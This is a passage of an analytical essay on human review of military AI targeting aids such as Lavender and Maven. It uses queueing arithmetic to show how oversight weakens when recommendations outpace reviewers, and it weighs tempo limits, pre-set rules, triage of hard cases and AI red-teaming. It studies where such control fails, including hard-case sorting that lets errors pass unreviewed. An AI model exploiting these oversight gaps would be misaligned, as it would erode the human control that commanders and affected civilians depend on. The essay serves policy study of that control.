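*recommendations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60*

which is 80 × 3 ÷ 60, or four. Faris makes the general point that control depends on how many options a system produces in a given time compared with how long people need to examine them, and not on how sophisticated the algorithm is. By this measure, an improvement in the software can weaken control if it raises output and leaves the staff unchanged.

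Four reviewers would keep up only if recommendations arrived evenly and every review took exactly three minutes. If recommendations arrive at random and review times vary widely around that average (an exponential distribution), standard queueing theory gives these waits:

| Reviewers | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |
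| 5 | 80% | 100 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 26 seconds |

Without the extra reviewers, urgent recommendations can expire while waiting for review. But these reviewers look underused for much of the hour, which makes them an obvious target for staff cuts.

According to War on the Rocks, the widely cited pace of 1,000 American strikes on Iran in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds per decision. That figure assumes one person deciding on the strikes one after another, with no work done beforehand. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, each strike would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. When an army uses AI to produce more targets with a much smaller staff, both changes reduce the time available to review each target.

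The same arithmetic suggests that the number of targets alone need not limit reviewers to 20 seconds each. Faris reports that Lavender generated up to 37,000 potential targets. Twenty reviewers working eight hours a day could spend three minutes on each target and finish in about 12 days. But three minutes is very little time to decide whether someone may lawfully be killed. At two hours per target, the same team would need more than 460 working days, so a commander who required reviews of that length would have to accept far fewer targets.

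These calculations are about checking advice before approving it. They do not apply to unprompted takeovers.

### What could replace a quick approval?

A headquarters could slow the aid to a pace its reviewers can keep up with. Faris argues for regulating the tempo of decisions directly, and Amoroso and colleagues want systems that slow down where the stakes are highest. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human checkpoints when an operation reaches set escalation thresholds. An aid might then reroute a surveillance drone immediately but have to wait before a strike.

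In the example with 80 recommendations an hour, a limit of 20 would give one officer enough time for each, but the other 60 would be lost. Some of those might be targets that escape, or warnings that would have saved friendly troops. An opponent without such limits could act first. Commanders under attack would be tempted to lift the limits, which cannot slow an incoming missile. Tempo limits do much less harm in transport, where a slower ferry mostly means late passengers.

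Another option is for people to make decisions earlier, by setting rules and boundaries when they have time to take legal advice. Amoroso and colleagues build on a proposal by the International Committee of the Red Cross to limit how long, where and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate. In missile defence, there may be no time for any other kind of human judgement.

This gives up judgement about the particular case. Soldiers could have killed the two brothers in Kirkuk under a rule that allowed them to fire on anyone shooting a machine gun. A bad rule also causes the same mistake every time it applies. Mysyshyn told the hearing that if people build a system on the assumption that certain demographic traits make someone a lawful target, AI will not correct the assumption. Feldstein noted that when commanders decide how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within that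 limit.

The War on the Rocks essay proposes redesigning oversight so that people concentrate on the hardest judgements. Allied governments would agree in advance which decisions must stay with humans. AI would search for precedents, flag likely objections from allies, and act as a "red team" that constantly challenges the targeting system's recommendations.

The essay distinguishes between whether a strike is lawful and whether it is wise. In its example, a strike on a senior enemy commander in a compound near an important cultural site would be legal. But he is also involved in secret ceasefire talks that his death would probably end, and he is about to leave. A person has to weigh those considerations and answer for the choice, so the essay proposes reserving scarce human time for such decisions.

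Spending more time on hard cases would leave less for routine ones. Suppose the aid marks ten of the 80 hourly recommendations as hard, and the officer spends five minutes on each, leaving under nine seconds for each of the other 70. If three of the hour's four wrong recommendations are among the ten, the officer has a good chance of catching most of the errors. If errors are no more common among the marked cases than elsewhere, the marked cases will include only one error every two hours on average.

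This approach therefore depends on how well the system sorts the cases. A recommendation can look routine because the aid has missed something. The essay acknowledges a related "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. It also concedes that questioning the aid may use up the time the aid saves, and that the proposal would require more trust in AI than governments are comfortable with.

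An AI red team helps most if it uses different evidence from the aid it is challenging. According to Keating, Palantir responded to the Minab school strike with upgrades meant to make Maven re-examine its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. That check could catch an old entry that conflicts with newer data, but if every source in the system is out of date, it will produce the same wrong answer.

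Officers could also check a random sample of the cases marked as routine. In the example, if one of the 70 routine recommendations each hour is wrong and the officer thoroughly checks two, the officer will find an error about once every 35 hours. These checks would eventually show how often the sorting fails, but about 34 errors would go through for each one found.
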